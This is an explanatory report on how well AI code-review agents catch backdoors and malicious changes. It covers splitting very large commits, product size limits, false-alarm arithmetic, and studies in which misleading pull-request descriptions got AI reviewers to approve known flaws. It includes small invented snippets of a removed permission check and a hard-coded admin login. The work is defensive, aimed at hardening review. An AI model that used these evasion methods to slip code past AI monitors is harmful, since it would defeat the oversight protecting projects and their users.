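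Despite the high false alarm rate, even the better of the two configurations let through 14 of 63 malicious changes (22%). CodeRabbit wrongly blocked none of the six controls it reviewed, but six cases are too few to establish that its false alarm rate is low.

### What newer models change

PRWeaver did not test the strongest models available by autumn 2026, such as Claude Opus 5 and the GPT-6 models. Yang and colleagues measured how quickly AI reviewers have improved, but they used ordinary bugs made by honest developers rather than planted code. Their benchmark contains 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects, and each pull request has a bug that was later confirmed and fixed. The reviewers were not told that a bug was present.

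Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the February 2026 models, found 47.7% of the bugs within its five most serious findings. Claude Opus 5, from July, found 71.9%. Human reviewers had caught about half of the bugs before the change was merged. Opus 5 found 79.6% of those and 64.2% of the ones the reviewers had missed. The 64.2% figure is the better guide to detecting planted code, because the author of such code is trying to get it past human review.

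Part of the improvement comes from longer reports. Opus 5 produced about six findings per review and Opus 4.6 about two. If only the first finding counts, Opus 5 detects roughly 42% and Opus 4.6 roughly 36%, a difference of six points instead of 24. Someone has to read the additional findings. The benchmark also can't provide a false alarm rate, because every pull request in it contains a bug.

Performance also fell by up to 25.5% when Yang and colleagues moved from open-source projects to two large private repositories. Only 22.8% of the bugs in those repositories were visible from the diff alone, compared with 46.1% in the open-source set. Chen and colleagues saw a similar pattern with malicious changes. CodeRabbit identified the flaw in 16 of the 24 cases where the evidence was in the changed files, and in none of the seven where it was elsewhere.

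No published test appears to show how often the strongest models of late 2026 catch malicious code planted in a pull request. Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) report a best pass rate of 49%, by Claude Opus 4.6, but they tested for backdoors in compiled programs, which is a different task from reading a diff. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) cites the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 and for GPT-6 models, but it is about vulnerabilities in general.

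### No direct test on a very large commit

No published test appears to have measured how often AI reviewers find malicious code hidden in a single commit of many thousands of lines. The available evidence on how the size of a change affects detection concerns ordinary bugs, mostly in much smaller changes.

The most careful estimate comes from Yang and colleagues, who compared detection across pull requests while adjusting for other differences, such as the model, the programming language and whether the bug was visible in the diff. The odds of detection (bugs found divided by bugs missed) were 0.591 times as high for a change one standard deviation larger on a logarithmic scale. At that rate, a reviewer that finds 72% of bugs in changes of one size would find about 60% in changes one standard deviation larger. Changes that mixed several kinds of file, such as source code, tests and configuration,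 were also harder to review. These are associations, and something else about large changes could explain part of them.

Kumar and colleagues report a far steeper decline, but their comparison is weaker. Claude Haiku 4.5's F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and detection rate, fell from 0.657 on diffs of fewer than ten lines to 0.043 on diffs of more than 150. The smallest diffs contained artificial bugs that the team had inserted, while the largest came from real projects, so the comparison mixes the effect of size with that of realistic code. There were only 14 large diffs, and the longest was 562 lines.

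Neither study supports a specific detection rate for a backdoor in a large commit, such as one of 10,000 lines. Applying Yang and colleagues' estimate there would assume that the same relationship holds for changes much larger than usual, and that reviewers detect planted code the way they detect accidental bugs. PRWeaver, which had the model read many pull requests together, avoids the second assumption, but it tested only Claude Haiku 4.5 and used a collection of unrelated changes.

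## Splitting a large commit for review

AI agents already produce changes far larger than any in those tests. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner merged one that added just over a million lines to Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser and has more than 22 million downloads a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days. Lamb and colleagues found that the largest diffs did not fit in context windows, so a team that wants an AI review of such a change must first split it, and the split determines which lines a reviewer sees together.

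### How Sumner reviewed the Bun port

Up to 64 agents worked at a time, all running Anthropic's Claude models. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two others looked for faults and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewing agents had their own context windows, could not see the writer's reasoning and were told to assume the code was wrong. In a trial on three files, they compared each translation with the original and with two guides to the translation rules.

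The reviewers caught some serious bugs from the diff alone. In one case, the new code called a library function to close a data channel, but Rust would have released the channel's memory while the library was still using it. The code compiled and looked plausible. A model could find the fault using a few lines of the diff and knowledge of how the library worked, without reading the rest of the change.

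In this first stage, the agents reviewed files rather than commits. Three commits added a total of 251,616 lines in one hour on 4 May, far too much for one reading. The original files averaged about 370 lines of code.

Sumner checked that the reviewing agents were catching real differences from the original code, and he read much of the new code side by side with the original. The new code was merged only after Bun's entire test suite had passed on six combinations of operating system and processor. On one Linux system, the suite ran 60,624 tests.

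The translation still introduced 19 known regressions, faults that the old version did not have, which the team has since fixed. In one, an agent left a placeholder value of 64 for the size of a storage block. That cut the number of file names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. Anyone reading the file could see the number, but its effect depended on code elsewhere and on the size of users' projects.

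The Bun port shows that a team can organise the review of a million-line change, but nobody planted a backdoor to test whether the review would catch it. After the merge, the team also completed 11 rounds of AI security review, but Sumner does not report how many problems those rounds found. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes the models.

The port was also easier to check than most large changes because the reviewers could compare it with the Zig original. Code with no counterpart there should have stood out, whereas a new feature has no original to compare it with. Gergely adds in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that a project like this needs an extremely robust test suite and a motivated engineer who knows the code very well.

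### What review products do with oversized changes

Commercial products handle oversized changes differently, according to documentation from Hacktron, Anthropic, Qodex and Harness (*Limits and quotas*). GitHub (2026) announced in August that it had removed the size limit from Copilot's code review.

| Product | Documented size limit | What happens to a larger change |
|---|---|---|
| Hacktron Review | 500 changed files | The tool skips it |
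| Claude Code's "ultra" review | 500 changed files or 8,000 changed lines by default | The tool refuses it and names the limits |
| Qodex | 200 KB of diff | The tool cuts off the rest |
| Harness AI Code Review | None | The tool tries to review it, but may fail |
| GitHub Copilot | None now; previously 300 files or 20,000 lines | The tool reviews it |

The Bun port exceeds every number in the table. It changed about 2,188 files, according to Techzine's *Bun takes a surprising step from Zig to Rust*.

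The Claude Code limits apply to reviews that a developer starts by command. Anthropic's *Code Review* describes a separate service that examines GitHub pull requests automatically, using several agents and the full codebase. Anthropic says the service costs $15–25 per review on average, and more for larger or more complex changes.

A skipped change can look like one that passed. When Hacktron Review finds nothing, the check passes and the tool leaves no comment. A developer who sees no comment on a 600-file pull request may assume that the tool reviewed it and found nothing, when the tool skipped it. Hacktron does not state what result the check shows for a skipped pull request. Qodex skips draft pull requests and gives them a neutral result. If a project's merge rules accept neutral results as well as passes, skipping has the same effect as approval.

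Truncation is harder to notice because the tool still reviews part of the change and can report that part as clean. At 40 characters a line, Qodex's 200 KB is about 5,000 lines. Files can also go missing before the model receives anything. GitHub's interface for comparing two commits returns at most 300 changed files, so a program that relies on it has to check whether the list is complete.

If Harness fails to review a very large pull request, it shows an error on one of its review criteria rather than a clear message about size. Harness advises users to suspect size first when reviews of large pull requests fail inconsistently and reviews of small ones succeed.

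Some products also skip certain files, regardless of the size of the change. According to GitHub, Copilot does not review log files, SVG images or dependency files such as package.json. Dependency files list the outside packages that a program installs, so they need a separate check. Repository administrators can also exclude paths of their choice (GitHub, 2026).

A project can detect most of these gaps by having the review tool record every file it read in full, then comparing that record with the files in the diff. Any file missing from the record still needs a review.

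### Datadog's splitting procedure

Datadog's system cuts a large diff repeatedly until the pieces are small enough to judge. Where possible, it cuts at the start of the next file, which Git marks with a line beginning "diff --git". Otherwise, it cuts at the end of an earlier line. If it can't do that either, for example because a compressed file has all its code on one very long line, it cuts within the line.

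This order keeps each file whole where possible, but Git normally lists files by path, so two files that depend on each other can end up far apart.

The model classifies each piece in turn as benign or malicious. The system then gives the whole pull request the most severe verdict and combines the reasons into one explanation. In an example from Lamb and colleagues, the system divides a diff into seven pieces. The model classifies six as benign and one as malicious, so the system flags the pull request as malicious.

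A majority vote would have passed that change by six to one. A backdoor as short as the one in vsFTPd could fit in a single piece. Under Datadog's rule, no number of harmless pieces can override a malicious verdict on that piece. Judging the pieces separately also avoids reading them together, which sharply reduced detection in PRWeaver.

Lamb and colleagues compare the procedure to walking a binary tree, in which each branch divides in two. Ten rounds of halving would produce 1,024 pieces, each needing a separate request to the model, so a very large diff can take a long time. The system allows for long waits but also limits the number of rounds and pieces. Lamb and colleagues do not explain what happens to a diff that reaches those limits. If the system left some of it unread, the effect would be the same as truncation.

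### Cloudflare's specialist reviewers

Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a system that divides a review by subject among up to seven specialist agents, covering areas such as security, performance and documentation. A coordinating agent starts them and combines their findings.

The system saves the diff as a separate patch for each changed file. Each specialist opens only the patches relevant to its subject but can also search the rest of the repository. No agent has to read the whole diff at once, but the security specialist may never open a patch that looks unrelated to security.

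The coordinator merges duplicate findings and drops those it classifies as speculative, trivial or wrong. If a finding is unclear, it reads the source code. The rules favour approval, so one warning in an otherwise clean change does not block it. Several warnings that suggest a pattern of risk make the coordinator withdraw any earlier approval, and one critical finding blocks the merge.

Cloudflare's design has an advantage when the evidence is spread out. If seven pieces of a commit each look slightly odd but not malicious, Datadog's rule that the most severe verdict always wins produces a benign result, whereas Cloudflare's coordinator might detect the pattern. But the coordinator can also discard a correct finding as speculative, which cannot happen under Datadog's rule.

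The number of agents depends on the size of the change. A change of more than 100 lines or 50 files gets the full set of specialists, as does any change to a file whose path suggests it is related to security. Most specialists have five minutes each, and the whole group has 25. The security specialist could run out of time on a very large diff, so a project would need to treat its missing report as a failed review.

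Before the agents start, the system also removes some files from the diff, including lists of exact dependency versions, copies of outside code stored in the repository and most automatically generated files. A project that does the same could regenerate these files itself and compare the results with what the author submitted.

Between 10 March and 9 April 2026, Cloudflare's system completed 131,246 reviews at an average cost of $1.19. It reported about 1.2 findings per review, and 484 of the security specialist's 11,985 findings were critical. Cloudflare does not report how many problems the system missed. It says the system cannot replace human review or confirm whether every program that depends on a changed interface has been updated.

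### How false alarms add up

Each extra piece gives the reviewer another chance to raise a false alarm, and under Datadog's rule a single one flags the whole change. Suppose the reviewer wrongly flags a harmless piece with probability f. The piece then passes with probability 1 − f. If errors on different pieces are independent, all n pieces pass with probability (1 − f)^n, so the chance of at least one false alarm is:

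1 − (1 − f)^n

| False alarm rate per piece | 7 pieces | 100 pieces | 1,000 pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 0.2% | 3% | 26% |
| 1% | 7% | 63% | over 99.9% |

The Bun port had 1,448 original files with two reviewers each, or 2,896 reviews in the first stage alone. If each review had a 0.03% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 58%. The 0.03% is Datadog's published rate for whole pull requests, so it serves here only as an example of a low rate.

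Errors on pieces of the same change are probably not independent. If a model mistakes a harmless pattern, such as encoded test data, for an attack, it will tend to do so wherever that pattern appears. The false alarms then cluster in fewer changes, so the chance that a particular change has at least one is lower than the formula gives. Whether or not the errors are independent, that chance can't exceed n × f, which is 30% for 1,000 pieces with a false-alarm rate of 0.03% each.

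A tool would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.001% per piece, or one in 100,000, to keep the rate for a 1,000-piece change down to 1%. A test would need about 300,000 harmless pieces to establish a rate that low with 95% confidence, even if the tool raised no false alarms.

A high false-alarm rate on very large changes may be tolerable if such changes are rare. At the 26% rate, ten harmless 1,000-piece changes a week would lead to an average of 2.6 being flagged. The reviewer's reasons can also point a person to the piece that caused the alarm, which takes far less time to check than the whole change.

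### What a reviewer can miss between pieces

Splitting also makes it harder to detect an attack whose parts look acceptable on their own. Take an invented program that stores customers' invoices. One file has a function that fetches an invoice, and the commit removes its check on who owns it. In this diff, a minus sign marks a removed line:

```
 def load_invoice(user, number):
     invoice = database.find(number)
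-    if invoice.owner != user:
-        raise PermissionError
     return invoice
```

In another file, the same commit adds a download page, with plus signs marking the new lines:

```
+def download(request):
+    invoice = load_invoice(request.user, request.number)
+    return invoice.as_pdf()
```

A reviewer who sees only the first piece can tell that a check was removed, but not whether the author moved it into the code that calls the function. A reviewer who sees only the second piece finds an ordinary call that passes along the user's identity, as if the function still checked it. Both might return a benign verdict, in which case taking the more severe of the two would still give a benign result. A reviewer who reads the files together can see that any logged-in customer can download anyone's invoices.

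A reviewer that flagged every removed check would catch this one, but it would also raise a false alarm whenever an honest author moved a check to another file.

If the download page had already existed, the commit would only have removed the check, and the page would not have appeared in the diff. Even after reading the entire diff at once, the reviewer would have needed to look elsewhere in the repository. CodeRabbit missed the flaw in every such case that Chen and colleagues tested.

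### Ways to connect the pieces

No published test appears to compare the main remedies on malicious code planted in very large commits, so the arguments for each remedy are based mostly on how it works.

Reviewers can also split a commit along call paths instead of file boundaries. Software can build a call graph, a map of which functions call which, and use it to group a changed function with the code that calls it. In the invoice example, the model would then receive the removed check and the download page together. Hacktron uses call graphs to follow a change into code outside the edited lines.

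Grouping code by call path is less useful for a function that hundreds of others call, because the group may not fit in the context window. It also misses connections that do not involve a call, such as a setting that one part of a program saves and another reads later.

A reviewer that can search the repository could find both kinds of connection. When it sees the removed check, it could look up every use of `load_invoice` and find the download page, provided the version it searches includes the new commit. But the model may not run that search, and access to earlier changes raised detection only modestly in PRWeaver.

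When GitHub's CI service is unavailable, Copilot still produces a review but doesn't search the whole repository for context, according to GitHub. A project that relies on this search should check that it ran.

A second pass over summaries depends less on what each reviewer decides to look up. The reviewer of each piece would record which checks the code removes and which it relies on, and another model would then compare the records. In the invoice example, one record would show that `load_invoice` no longer checks the owner, and the other would show that the download page depends on that check.

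Splitting a commit this way works only if the first model records the right facts. Asking it fixed questions about removed checks, new network connections and new ways to log in is safer than asking for a free summary, because a summary may omit an edit that looks minor. Length is also a problem, since 1,000 records of 100 words come to 100,000 words. Even with the right facts, the second model may fail to connect them, as the reviewer did in PRWeaver's "trust this browser" case.

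Cloudflare's coordinator is close to this design, but it combines the specialists' findings rather than records of every piece. If no specialist reports the removed check, the coordinator may have no record of it.

If a project requires smaller commits, the author must split the work, which may be easy for an AI agent. Each part can then have a clear purpose, and the project can run its tests after every merge. Yang and colleagues found an association between size and missed bugs, which also favours smaller changes.

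Small commits do not solve the invoice problem by themselves. One pull request could remove the check on Monday and another could add the download page on Thursday, and each could look reasonable on its own. The author also decides how to split the work, so a project that distrusts the author should not rely on that split. The project can have the reviewer look at recent related changes too, or review the combined result before a release.

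Smaller changes may also get a lighter review. Under Cloudflare's rules, a 5,000-line change gets every specialist. If the author split it into fifty 100-line changes, each would get only four agents, including the coordinator, unless it touched a file whose path suggested it was security-related. A project that sets a size limit therefore needs to make sure its tool does not review changes under that limit less thoroughly.

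Some changes are hard to divide. Sumner translated Bun all at once because a gradual port would have added temporary code and made maintenance painful during the transition. A team that receives such a change can review it file by file, as Sumner's agents did, and then have another reviewer trace every removed or weakened check through the finished repository. The trace covers the connections between files that a file-by-file review is most likely to miss.

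## Checking the author's description against the code

A reviewer that finds a removed check still has to decide whether the author had a good reason to remove it. Usually the only stated reason is the one the author gives in the pull request's title or description, a commit message or a code comment. If the change hides a backdoor, the attacker or an agent working for them may have written that text.

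Review tools normally give the model the author's description along with the diff. PR-Agent also includes the branch name, according to *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026).

When a change is honest, the author's description helps the reviewer understand its intent. A diff can show that a login function no longer accepts an old password format, but not whether the author meant to drop the format or deleted the code by accident. The reviewer can also compare the description with the code. For example, Datadog's system listed a misleading commit message among its reasons for flagging the tj-actions attack.

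### How a claim of safety changes the verdict

In March 2026, Mitropoulos and colleagues measured how much such claims influence a model. They used 247 vulnerable files and 250 patched ones from their sample of real security fixes, and gave each file to four models with five prompts. One prompt was neutral, two suggested or asserted that the code had a vulnerability, and two suggested or asserted that it had none. The task and the code stayed the same across prompts.

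The four models date from 2024. A later version of the study, *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026), added two Claude models from 2025. The table compares the neutral prompt with the one that firmly asserted safety.

| Model | Vulnerable files flagged, neutral | Vulnerable files flagged, "safe" | Patched files flagged, neutral | Patched files flagged, "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
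| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 3.6% | 96.8% | 2.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 8.5% | 68.4% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 53.8% | 95.2% | 49.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 79.4% | 92.8% | 66.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 75.5% | 95.7% | 54.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 88.8% | 88.0% | 71.2% |

Among the 2024 models, claiming that the code was safe cut detection by 16 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and by more than 93 for GPT-4o-mini. Claiming that a bug was present changed the false alarm rate little for most models, which already flagged nearly every file. Claiming that the code was safe cut false alarms about as sharply as detection, making the models less likely to flag any code, vulnerable or not.

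The patched columns overstate the false alarm rate, because about a quarter of the 240 alarms the team checked by hand pointed to a different, real bug.

The detection columns also overstate performance, because many alarms on vulnerable files named the wrong problem. Of Opus 4.5's alarms on these files, 54.0% identified the actual flaw with the neutral prompt and 61.5% did with the claim of safety. Multiplying these figures by the detection rates shows that Opus 4.5 correctly identified the flaw in about 52% of the vulnerable files without the claim and 55% with it. For Sonnet 4.5, the same calculation gives 41% and 44%. So for these two models, the claim mostly removed alarms that named the wrong problem. But GPT-4o-mini identified only eight of the 247 flaws with the claim.

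Shahriar and colleagues also tested eight models across three programming languages, and in each model detection and false alarms rose or fell together. They kept the code fixed and varied the author's reputation, the wording of the task and the result of an earlier scan. Switching between reassuring and alarming versions shifted verdicts by an average of 33.2% for the wording, 23.5% for the earlier result and 18.4% for the author's reputation. Verdicts on flaws that require reasoning about what the code means were 1.3 to 2 times as susceptible to these changes as verdicts on flaws with a recognisable pattern. A backdoor that loosens an existing check is probably in the more susceptible group.

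### Hiding the description

The later version's attack study tested Claude Code and CodeRabbit, set up as in real projects, and let the attacker revise the accompanying text after each rejection. The tools eventually approved 32 of 33 known flaws.

Mitropoulos and colleagues had already tested a defence in March, hiding the description from the reviewer and instructing the model to ignore any such text. This restored detection in every case with an interactive assistant and in about 94% of those with an autonomous agent. The later version tested hiding the text without the instruction.

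| Text hidden from the reviewer | Flaws Claude Code still approved (of 17) | Flaws CodeRabbit still approved (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 15 |
| Description | 5 | 11 |
| Description and commit message | 1 | 4 |
| Description and code comments | 1 | 4 |
| All three | 1 | 3 |

When all three were hidden, the tools approved only changes that they also approved when the text just named the changed files. Claude Code's remaining miss affected only a configuration that the project does not recommend. CodeRabbit's three misses came from a bug in its software, and it rejected all three changes once the team simulated a fix.

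CodeRabbit still approved 11 of the 16 flaws when only the description was hidden, so a project that relies on this defence has to hide commit messages and comments too. Removing them from the prompt may not be enough, because an agent such as Claude Code can find the commit message in the Git history. A safer method is to give the reviewer a copy of the repository in which the change has a neutral message. Names in the code remain visible and can still mislead the reviewer, since a function called `verify_owner` may not verify anything.

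Instructions alone seem to be weaker protection. Shahriar and colleagues found that standard prompt-based defences, such as telling the model to ignore everything except the code, did not stop their attack. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes similar findings from ALIBI, a study of false safety claims in code comments. In that study, separating the code from comments the model could not verify worked better than telling the model to distrust them.

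Alexopoulos and colleagues tested the redactions only on malicious changes, so they did not measure how many more false alarms a reviewer raises on benign changes when it cannot read the explanation.

### SEVRA-Bench and claims that agents cannot verify

In June 2026, Melo and colleagues published SEVRA-Bench, a test of how review agents respond when a pull request's author controls both the code and its description. Its 1,062 pull requests reintroduce publicly known flaws of ten types, and each comes with one of 15 kinds of misleading description. Eight agents could read files and search the code before approving or rejecting a change. The team had condensed the project history so that the agents could not look up the original fix.

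The agents were instructed to review the pull request, and the prompt did not mention security. The results therefore measure whether an agent raises a security concern without being asked to look for one. An agent with explicit security instructions might do better.

Agents running on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Zhipu AI's GLM-5 rejected more than about 70% of the changes under every kind of description. The other five agents, which ran on GPT-5.4-nano, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok Code Fast, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Flash, had rejection rates about 20 points lower on average. Under the most effective descriptions, their rates fell below 40%. With one kind of description, Grok Code Fast rejected only 10% of the changes, while DeepSeek V4-Flash rejected 80%.

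Rejections for the right reason were less common. Melo and colleagues used a language model to judge whether the agent had identified the underlying security problem and checked some of its judgments by hand. The two strongest agents did well on flaws that let an attacker insert commands and much worse on memory errors.

| Flaw type | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (inserting commands into a database query) | over 80% | over 80% |
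| Code injection (making the program run the attacker's code) | over 80% | over 80% |
| Out-of-bounds read (reading memory past the end of the data) | below 50% | the only agent not below 50% |
| Use-after-free (using memory after releasing it) | 30% | 20% |

Part of the gap comes from the scoring. Agents often explained correctly that removing a length check allowed reads outside the data. These explanations received no credit for security reasoning because they left out how an attacker could exploit the flaw, although a maintainer could still tell from them what to fix.

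The selection of test cases also lowered the scores. The team began with 2,250 pull requests and kept only those that Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4-nano had wrongly approved, which removed 53%. An agent that rejected 70% of the remaining pull requests and all the discarded ones would score 86% on the full set.

The filter biased the results most against Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-nano, because both were also among the eight agents tested. If their published scores reuse the filtering runs, each change was approved by at least one of them, so their rejection rates cannot add up to more than 100%. Fresh runs would reduce this bias but not remove it. The filter also changed the mix of flaws, leaving 148 out-of-bounds reads but only 65 SQL injections.

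SEVRA-Bench includes no benign pull requests in its main experiment or appendix, so, like PRWeaver, it provides no false alarm rate.

The missing controls matter less for comparisons between descriptions of the same code. GLM-5 accepted some changes when they came with the kind of description that misled it most, but it rejected over 80% of those changes when the same code had a different description. It could therefore detect the problem in most of these changes, but the description affected its verdict.

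Agents were best at resisting a false description when the diff contradicted it, for example when the description mentioned new tests that were not there. They tended to defer to claims they could not verify, such as those about records outside the repository. They also accepted some claims they could have verified. An agent would notice a deleted check, repeat the author's explanation that other code did the same job, and approve the change without looking at that code. One PRWeaver reviewer made a similar mistake without any such explanation when it took two dangerous edits for deliberate compromises.

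The two strongest agents resisted false descriptions in different ways. Opus 4.7 described the submission as manipulation or an attempted attack in about a quarter of its reviews. GPT-5.5 did so in fewer than 1%, but it investigated more than the other agents and rejected many changes because the code did not match the description. An agent can therefore resist a false description without suspecting its author if it checks the description against the code.

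### Whether code comments mislead reviewers

Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, found much less cause for concern. He wrote 100 short programs, each with one vulnerability, and tested eight models on versions that differed only in their comments. False assurances in the comments changed detection rates by between −4 and +5 percentage points, depending on the model, and none of the changes was statistically significant. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 95% to 94%, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 from 53% to 58%.

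This conflicts less with the other studies than it seems to. Thornton wrote the comments once and did not revise them after a failure, and Alexopoulos and colleagues also found that fixed, prewritten assurances almost never helped the attacker. The model's task in Thornton's study was also easier. The programs were typically 15 to 60 lines long, so the model could see all the evidence, and the prompt asked for vulnerabilities. The SEVRA-Bench agents received only a general request for a review, and some of the claims they read were about code or records elsewhere.

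An average near zero can hide individual failures. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) points to 28 cases in Thornton's data where a model found a flaw in the bare code but missed it when the comments were present. Fourteen of these came from the standard prompt, but with that prompt the same five commercial models also had 13 cases where they found a flaw only when the comments were present. Thornton ran each combination once, so variation between runs could explain many of the changes in both directions. A prompt that told the models to treat all comments as untrusted reduced the 14 misses to four.

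Thornton then tried four defences on 57 earlier misses. Removing all comments recovered 17 of them, and reviewing the code both with and without comments recovered 20. Adding the findings of a static analyser, a program that searches code for known kinds of error without running it, recovered 27. Warning the model about suspicious comments recovered none.

He advises against removing comments, mainly because DeepSeek Chat's detection rate fell from 93% to 89% without them. But that difference was not statistically significant in his own test comparing bare code with commented code, so it is weak evidence against hiding comments, especially if a second review still includes them.

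The static analyser's advantage may also be smaller in practice. Thornton had confirmed that such tools could detect every flaw in his set, but this will not be true of a backdoor with no known pattern. He did not measure false alarms for any of the defences. Accepting every finding from two reviews produces at least as many false alarms as accepting every finding from just one of them.

### Verifying each claim

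Reviewers normally work out what the author claims while testing whether it is true. Melo and colleagues recommend doing these as two separate tasks. A project can also include one review in which the reviewer never sees the author's description.

The reviewer first does a blind review, recording its findings on the code without seeing the description, the author's name, the original commit message or the comments. A separate model then reads the hidden text and lists each claim that affects whether the change is safe. It rewrites each claim as a neutral question, because Shahriar and colleagues found that the wording of a task can change the verdict. For example, "Confirm that the removed check was redundant" becomes "Which code checks the owner after this change?"

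The next step is to answer each question from evidence that the author did not write for this change. Suppose the invented invoice commit from the previous section, which removed an ownership check and added a download page, came with these four claims.

| Author's claim | How to check it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Every page that loads an invoice already checks its owner | Find every use of `load_invoice` and read the surrounding code | Contradicted: the download page has no check |
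| The function's behaviour is unchanged | Request another customer's invoice from the old and new versions of the function | Contradicted: the old version refuses and the new one returns it |
| All tests pass | Read the CI result for this exact commit | Supported, but no test covers ownership |
| The security team agreed to the change | Ask the team, or find a record that the team itself created | Unverified until the team confirms |

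An unverified claim in the author's description should not count as evidence. If the justification for removing a check depends on such a claim, a person needs to determine whether it is true before the merge. A claim that the code contradicts is worth reporting even when the code looks harmless, although honest authors also write wrong or outdated descriptions.

A second review can then use the supported claims to explain edits that looked strange without them. It may add findings, but it should dismiss a finding from the blind review only by citing code or a test result, not the author's explanation. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* describes a similar rule in OpenAI's Codex Security, which treats text in the repository as data and drops a finding only on evidence from the source code. The second reviewer should not receive an overall "safe" verdict from the first,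 because earlier results swayed the models that Shahriar and colleagues tested.

The same rule should apply to automatic steps before the review. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* reports that some tools drop a finding or skip a whole file because of a marker in the code. Whoever writes a change could add such a marker, so a project should keep its list of exceptions in settings that the change cannot edit.

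The procedure requires at least one extra review, and the model that lists the claims can miss one. In a large commit, the reviewer of each piece can check claims about the functions in it, but "no change in behaviour" applies to the whole commit, so checking it requires running tests as well as reading the code. No published study appears to have tested the full procedure, and neither SEVRA-Bench nor the experiments on hidden descriptions were designed to test very large commits.

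### When the same model family writes and reviews the code

Even when the author's name is hidden, a model might be more lenient towards a commit from its own model family if it recognises or prefers the style of code it would write itself. No published study appears to have measured this for malicious changes in pull requests, but a few report relevant results.

*Broken by Default* (2026) took 89 pieces of AI-generated code that an automated prover had found vulnerable and returned them to the models that wrote them. The models flagged 70 of the 89 (78.7%) as vulnerable, so they could often criticise their own work. Without a comparison with their reviews of other models' code, this figure cannot show whether they were more lenient towards their own.

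*SPLASH* (2026) comes closer to such a comparison. It used one model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, to examine alternative programs for the same task so that a scoring method could pick out a secure one. Qwen had written some of the programs itself, and leaving those out did not change the 74.5% success rate. This gives no sign that Qwen favoured its own code, but the task was to rank short programs against one another, not to decide whether to approve a change.

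A model might also be too trusting of descriptions written in its own style. In the Claude Code tests from their attack study, Alexopoulos and colleagues used the same model to write the descriptions and review the changes, and they left other pairings to future work. For SEVRA-Bench, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the descriptions, but newer models from those two families were the hardest to mislead. These newer models were also among the most capable tested, so their ability could have hidden a modest bias.

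Measuring leniency requires at least two models that both write and review. Let D(A,B) be reviewer A's detection rate on bad changes written by model B. The comparison is then:

[D(A,A) − D(A,B)] − [D(B,A) − D(B,B)]

If A's changes are easier to judge, both reviewers do better on them and the difference cancels out. A negative result means that the models detect less in their own work than their general ability would predict. Suppose A detects 60% of the bad changes it wrote and 70% of B's, while B detects 72% of A's and 68% of its own. The result is (60 − 70) − (72 − 68), or −14 points. The test also needs harmless changes from both models. A reviewer that flags fewer changes of both kinds in its own code is more lenient, while one that misses only the bad changes may have the same blind spot when reviewing as when writing.

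Until someone runs such a test, using a reviewer from another model family is a reasonable precaution, unless that reviewer is much weaker. Stronger agents did better than weaker ones by an average of about 20 points in SEVRA-Bench, and the benefit of changing families is still unknown.

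## Accidental weaknesses and false alarms on ordinary code

A change can let outsiders into a program even when its author is honest and its description is accurate. For example, a coding agent might leave a test password in the code. Plenty of harmless code looks very similar, so a reviewer that catches most of these mistakes may also raise many false alarms.

### How honest authors leave a way in

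| Weakness | How an honest author comes to write it | When similar code is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded password | To connect to a database quickly during development | The password opens only a throwaway test database |
| Debug login left in | To let automatic tests in without a real account | The released program leaves that code out |
| Disabled certificate check | To get past an error from a test server | The code only ever connects to that test server |
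| Missing permission check | By assuming that other code makes the check | Other code does make it |

When a program connects securely to a server, it checks the server's certificate to confirm the server's identity. If the program skips this check, anyone who controls part of the network between them can pose as the server and read or alter the traffic. In `requests`, a widely used Python library, `verify=False` turns the check off.

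Chaddha and Cao, in *Inside the benchmark*, describe two missing permission checks in applications they built for testing. A user with a disabled account kept full access to an insurance-style claims program, and a manager at one bank branch could freeze accounts at others. They say only Neo, their company's own scanner, found these flaws.

AI models make these mistakes too. An analysis reported by SiliconANGLE (2025) listed hard-coded credentials among the common flaws in code from models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The analysis attributed them partly to the models repeating insecure code from their training data. Newer models may do this less often.

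### Why the code does not reveal intent

Suppose a team asks a coding agent to add automatic tests to an invented web shop. The commit has 4,000 lines, nearly all of them tests, but it also adds two lines to the login function:

```
 def login(name, password):
+    if name == "qa" and password == "blue-kettle-7":
+        return start_session(role="admin")
     user = database.find_user(name)
```

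The agent may have needed an administrator account for the tests and set one up the quickest way, or an attacker may have wanted these two lines and asked for the tests as cover. The code is the same either way, so a reviewer who reads only the code cannot tell which happened.

Other clues are weak. Either an honest author or an attacker could write a comment such as "remove before release". Tests that use the account make an innocent explanation more plausible, but an attacker could have arranged that too. A record of what the user asked the agent to do is better evidence, as long as the author cannot edit it.

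The merge decision doesn't depend on whether the author meant harm, because once the team releases this code, anyone who learns the password can log in as an administrator. Either way, the fix is to delete the lines and create the account in a database that only the tests use. A reviewer told to report only malicious code might take the login for an honest mistake and pass it. It's safer to ask who could gain access through the change and whether the project wants them to have it.

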